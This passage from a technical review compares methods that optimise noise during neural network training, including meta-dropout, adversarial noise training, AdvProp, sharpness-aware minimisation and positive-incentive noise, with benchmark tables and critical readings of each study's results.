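The method then changes θ to lower the loss of the adapted weights θ* on other examples from the same task. This provides a direct measure of performance on held-out data, which ordinary training lacks.

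Lee, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Dropout*, added a noise generator to this process. At each layer, the generator takes the features from the layer below and outputs a mean μ for each new feature. The network multiplies the new features by

z = log(1 + e^a), where a is Gaussian with mean μ and variance 1

Each practice task has three steps:

1. Draw noise for the training examples and take five gradient steps on the network's weights, leaving the generator unchanged.
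2. Classify the held-out examples with the adapted weights, setting a to its mean so that nothing is random.
3. Change both the starting weights and the generator to lower the held-out loss.

The trained generator supplies noise for the adaptation steps on a new task. Madaan and colleagues' Meta Noise Generator works similarly, but it is trained to minimise the loss on adversarial examples.

The table gives accuracy for tasks with one or five training examples per class. Each Omniglot task has 20 classes of handwritten characters, and each miniImageNet task has five classes of photographs.

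| Noise during adaptation | Omniglot, one | Omniglot, five | miniImageNet, one | miniImageNet, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (MAML) | 95.23% | 98.38% | 49.58% | 64.55% |
| Fixed Gaussian | 95.44% | 98.99% | 49.39% | 66.84% |
| Learned, same for every input | 94.36% | 98.26% | 50.31% | 66.97% |
| Learned scaling, no randomness | 95.99% | 97.78% | 50.75% | 65.62% |
| Meta-dropout | 96.63% | 98.73% | 51.93% | 67.42% |

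Lee, Nam and colleagues conclude that neither fixed noise nor noise that ignores the input beats MAML. Their table supports this only for tasks with one example per class. With five examples per class, fixed Gaussian noise beat MAML by 0.6 points on Omniglot and 2.3 on miniImageNet. It also beat meta-dropout on Omniglot, and meta-dropout's 0.6-point lead on miniImageNet is within the margin of error.

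Optimising the noise helped mainly when there was one example per class. A single image doesn't show how members of its class differ, and the generator may supply some of that information from earlier tasks. About half of the gain in that case came from learned scaling without any randomness.

More optimisation didn't always help. When the generator also learned the variance of the noise, accuracy fell in three of the four columns. Lee, Nam and colleagues also added meta-dropout to Meta-SGD, a version of MAML that learns its step sizes, but accuracy on five-example miniImageNet tasks stayed at 65.55%.

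### Blur, weather and sensor noise

ImageNet-C is a set of ImageNet test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Earlier studies had found that training on Gaussian noise helped little with other corruptions. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, obtained much better results by tuning the noise. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with noise added to half of each batch. The best standard deviation was 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

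They then replaced the Gaussian noise with a trained generator g. In their Adversarial Noise Training, the classifier's weights θ and the generator's weights φ compete:

minimise over θ the [ max over φ of the average of L(θ, x + g_φ(ξ), y) ], with ‖g_φ(ξ)‖₂ = ε

The generator receives only random numbers ξ, not the image. In the basic version, it treats each pixel separately, so it can change the distribution each pixel's noise is drawn from but can't produce patterns across pixels. A second version can produce patterns of up to 3 × 3 pixels. To stop the classifier from forgetting earlier noise, 20% of the training images receive noise from old versions of the generator.

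The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks. AugMix, a rival method, trains on mixtures of randomly edited images.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Learned noise, separate pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Learned noise, 3 × 3 patterns | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
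| Learned noise, no old generators | 75.7% | 48.9% | 46.5% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Tuned Gaussian noise gained 10.2 points, compared with 11.9 for the best learned noise in the table. Three of the 15 corruptions are types of noise, and the averages imply that the learned noise led by about 6 points on those three. On the other twelve it led by only 0.6 points, and the version with patterns had no lead. Without the old generators, learned noise did worse than Gaussian noise on both measures.

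The learned noise made the network much more tolerant of noise. The median Gaussian perturbation needed to change a label had an ℓ2 size of 137 after training on learned noise, compared with 75 after training on Gaussian noise and 39 after ordinary training. Very little of this tolerance carried over to blur and weather. AugMix was almost 3 points better than the best learned noise across all the non-noise corruptions, probably because its edits are more varied.

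Combining methods worked best on corrupted images. When Rusak and colleagues used patterned noise and also added training images repainted in different artistic styles, accuracy rose to 52.6% across all corruptions and 50.6% with noise corruptions excluded. However, accuracy on clean images fell to 74.1%.

### Adversarial examples as extra training data

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's features using their mean and variance across a batch of images. Clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, so a shared mean and variance fit neither group well.

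Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image but normalises them separately. All the other layers are shared. After training, the network keeps only the clean-image statistics, so prediction costs no more than before. The table compares AdvProp with training on the same mixture without separate statistics:

| Network, accuracy on ImageNet | Ordinary training | Mixture, shared statistics | AdvProp |
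|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Using separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images turned an accuracy loss into a gain on every ResNet, but made little difference on EfficientNet-B7. Xie and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn more similar features for the two kinds of image. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the large ResNet-200 still lost accuracy without separate statistics.

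The normalisation account also fits the Generative Adversarial Trainer, which raised clean accuracy with an ordinary mixture on a network without batch normalisation.

AdvProp's gains take a lot of computation. Mei, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Fast AdvProp*, repeated the ResNet-50 experiment and compared methods at equal cost:

| Training | Computation | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1× | 76.2% |
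| AdvProp, five-step attack | 7× | 77.0% |
| AdvProp, five-step attack, shortened | 1× | 66.8% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 3× | 77.5% |
| AdvProp, one-step attack, shortened | 1× | 73.9% |
| Fast AdvProp | 1× | 76.5% |

Fast AdvProp attacks only a small share of the images and reuses the attack's gradients to train the network. With equal computation, its gain was 0.3 points. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network trained with three or seven times the computation, so it doesn't show how much of the larger gains would have come from longer training alone. It also doesn't test random noise with separate statistics, which matters because Xie and colleagues found that giving ordinary image edits their own statistics also improved accuracy, by up to 0.3 points.

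### Noise in the weights

Training can also disturb the weights w instead of the images. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, look for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

minimise over w the [ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) approximates the inner maximum with one step, ε = ρ × ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖₂. It then updates the original weights w using the gradient at w + ε. Panacea takes the same kind of step on the loss for harmful answers. Because SAM needs two gradients per update, Foret and colleagues let the networks trained without SAM run for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still cut the error of a large network, WideResNet, from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100.

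Random weight perturbation replaces the maximum with an average over Gaussian noise:

minimise over w the average of L(w + ε), with ε drawn at random

Adding random noise to the weights needs only one gradient per update. But *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found that the noise had to be roughly 100 times as large as the perturbation used in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to raise the training loss by the same amount. Noise that large can stop training from converging. The paper therefore proposes averaging the gradient at the noisy weights with the gradient at the original weights.

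| Training | Gradients per update | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 78.10% | 82.51% | 76.62% |
| Random noise | 1 | 80.21% | 83.67% | 76.77% |
| SAM | 2 | 80.48% | 84.68% | 77.15% |
| Mixed random noise | 2 | 81.18% | 84.37% | 77.82% |

On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, plain random noise gave almost 90% of SAM's accuracy gain with half the computation, but on ImageNet it gave less than a third. The mixed version beat SAM in two of the three tests. Its two gradients can be computed in parallel, so training takes no longer than usual with enough hardware.

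The mixed version also had the advantage of more data, because it uses two different batches per update while SAM uses one batch twice. Using the same batch twice in a related version lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.24 points. The extra data may matter more on ImageNet, where Li and colleagues note that networks are usually undertrained.

A small amount of optimisation also helped random noise. When Li and colleagues made the noise smaller for weights with large past gradients, the one-gradient method reached 77.02% accuracy on ImageNet, close to SAM's.

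Results for random noise vary between studies. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 79.31% with ordinary training, 81.15% with SAM and 78.96% with the best random noise. This study kept the noise at a constant strength, whereas Li and colleagues increased it during training, which may explain why the results differ.

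When the finished network had to run with noisy weights, as it might on analogue hardware, the order of the two methods reversed as that noise grew. Under weak noise (σ = 0.02), SAM reached 79.1% accuracy and training with random noise reached 77.7%. Under stronger noise (σ = 0.05), training with random noise reached 71.0%, SAM 66.5% and ordinary training 56.2%. Jacobson and colleagues explain that large SAM perturbations push training too early into flat regions, where the gradients are too small to make progress. Gradually increasing the perturbation improved both methods.

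### Does SAM work by finding flat minima?

The usual explanation for SAM is that weights in a flat region of the loss generalise better. Foret and colleagues support it with a bound on the loss for new data:

loss on new data ≤ max over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + h(‖w‖₂²/ρ²)

Here h is an increasing function. The bound holds with high probability, but it doesn't show that SAM generalises better than ordinary training. Jacobson and colleagues note that such bounds have not explained SAM's results.

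The algorithm also departs from its stated objective because its gradient leaves out a second-order term. Accuracy fell when Foret and colleagues included that term in an initial experiment, but a more exact gradient should have helped if minimising the objective fully explained the algorithm's accuracy gains. Researchers are still studying why a gradient computed at the perturbed weights works well for updating the original ones, which *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) calls a fundamental question.

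Theory gives mixed support to the idea that SAM improves accuracy by finding flat minima. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) analyses which minima are stable under SAM and finds that SAM favours flat ones. But *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can settle in a minimum that isn't flat and generalise worse than ordinary gradient descent, and that a related method can still generalise worse even though it always finds a flat minimum. Its proofs show that flatness alone doesn't guarantee better accuracy, but they concern convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped, so they don't show what happens in neural networks.

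Part of the difficulty is that sharpness is hard to measure. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that rewriting a network's weights can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction. It proposes judging sharpness by the complexity of the function the network has learned. The plots of Li and colleagues show a similar problem. Networks trained with random noise seemed to lie in flatter regions than those trained with SAM, but they had higher curvature in their steepest direction and lower accuracy.

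Flatness might also connect noise in the weights with noise in the images. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that some changes to the input are equivalent to changes in the weights. If so, augmentation that flattens the loss around the images would also flatten it around the weights.

### Positive-incentive noise

Some researchers optimise noise to make the task easier. *Positive-incentive Noise* (2022) calls noise E helpful for a task T if knowing the noise reduces the task's entropy H, a measure of its uncertainty:

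H(T) > H(T | E)

For classification, H(T) is the average uncertainty about the label given the image. Noise that fits the definition isn't always safe to use, and the paper warns that too much of it also does harm.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Positive-incentive Noise*, turned this definition into a training method. Their generator receives an image x and its label y and outputs a variance for every pixel. They draw zero-mean Gaussian noise ξ with those variances and train the generator to minimise

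−log p(y | x + ξ)

The generator is trained to lower the classifier's ordinary loss on the noisy image, which is the same loss that error-minimising noise lowers in unlearnable examples. Fixing the noise's mean at zero should make it harder for the generator to encode the label in the image, though the pattern of variances could still reveal it. The classifier also keeps its usual training loss, so it doesn't depend on the noise alone.

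In pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, the generator put most of its noise on the background. It blurred a flower next to a butterfly, for example. The gains in accuracy were mostly small, as the results for two sizes of generator show:

| Classifier and dataset | No noise | Random noise | Small generator | Large generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.77% | 95.09% | 95.35% | 95.12% |
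| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 28.20% | 32.18% | 33.81% | 33.05% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 34.03% | 35.21% | 35.92% | 34.64% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.12% | 61.48% | 76.11% | 76.22% |

Optimised noise raised accuracy most on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ResNet-18 started from only 28%. Random noise achieved most of that gain, and randomly shifting the images did better than both kinds of noise, reaching 37.87%.

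The collapse in accuracy under random noise on ImageNet is weak evidence about random noise in general. Zhang and colleagues did not tune their noise, which had a standard deviation of 1 and was added to 10% of the pixels, giving an RMS size of about 0.32 over the whole image. Rusak and colleagues used larger noise, with an RMS size of 0.5, but it reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy by only 0.2 points when half of each batch stayed clean. Random rotations and shifts also reduced accuracy by between 4 and 15 points in Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, so their fine-tuning procedure probably handled all such changes badly.

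The noise generator is useful mainly during training. At prediction time there is no label, so the generator has to produce noise for every possible class, and the classifier then picks the class with the highest probability. Leaving out this noise made almost no difference to accuracy in most tests.

Zhang and colleagues also class adversarial perturbations as "pure noise", meaning noise that is useless for the task. AdvProp's results suggest that this view is too narrow, because a network can still learn something useful from noise that makes each image harder to classify.

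### Conditions for a gain, and exceptions

Optimising noise can help accuracy when the objective measures held-out performance. Meta-dropout directly lowers the loss on held-out examples, and the poison defence of Van and colleagues, which optimises its noise on validation images, lost less accuracy than friendly noise. Held-out data isn't essential, though, since SAM and AdvProp both improve clean accuracy using only the training loss.

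In an experiment by Li and colleagues, SAM's optimised perturbation helped only on the images used to compute it. When they computed it on one batch and applied it while training on another, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.48% to 78.30%, almost the same as with ordinary training. Random noise doesn't have this restriction, and the mixed version beat SAM on ImageNet with noise that doesn't depend on the images. The generator in Adversarial Noise Training doesn't take the images as input either.

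**The noise is small enough to preserve the label.** AdvProp changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps in its main tests, too little to alter what a picture shows. Within that range, the best limit depended on the network. The smallest EfficientNet reached 77.6% accuracy with a limit of 1 step and 77.1% with 4, while the largest of the eight did slightly better with 4. Too large a perturbation can reduce accuracy. In Jacobson and colleagues' tests, raising SAM's radius from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 81.15% to 72.34%. Random noise can be much larger, as with the Gaussian noise of about 128 brightness steps on ImageNet.

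Optimising noise can improve accuracy when the test distribution is close to the one used for optimisation. Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks, and in Rusak and colleagues' tests an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 29.1% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, 10 points below an ordinary ResNet-50. AdvProp, however, improved results on both clean and corrupted images.

Matching the training noise exactly to the noise expected in use isn't always best either. Rusak and colleagues also trained a network with the same five strengths of Gaussian noise that ImageNet-C uses, from 0.08 to 0.38. On the corruptions other than noise, it scored 45.2%, while a network trained at the single, larger strength of 0.5 scored 47.1%. For noise in the weights, Jacobson and colleagues found that the best training noise was stronger than the test noise at every strength they tested. Their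 explanation is that stronger noise raises the training loss but narrows the gap between training and test performance. A developer would therefore do better to choose the strength by validation accuracy than to match the noise expected in use.
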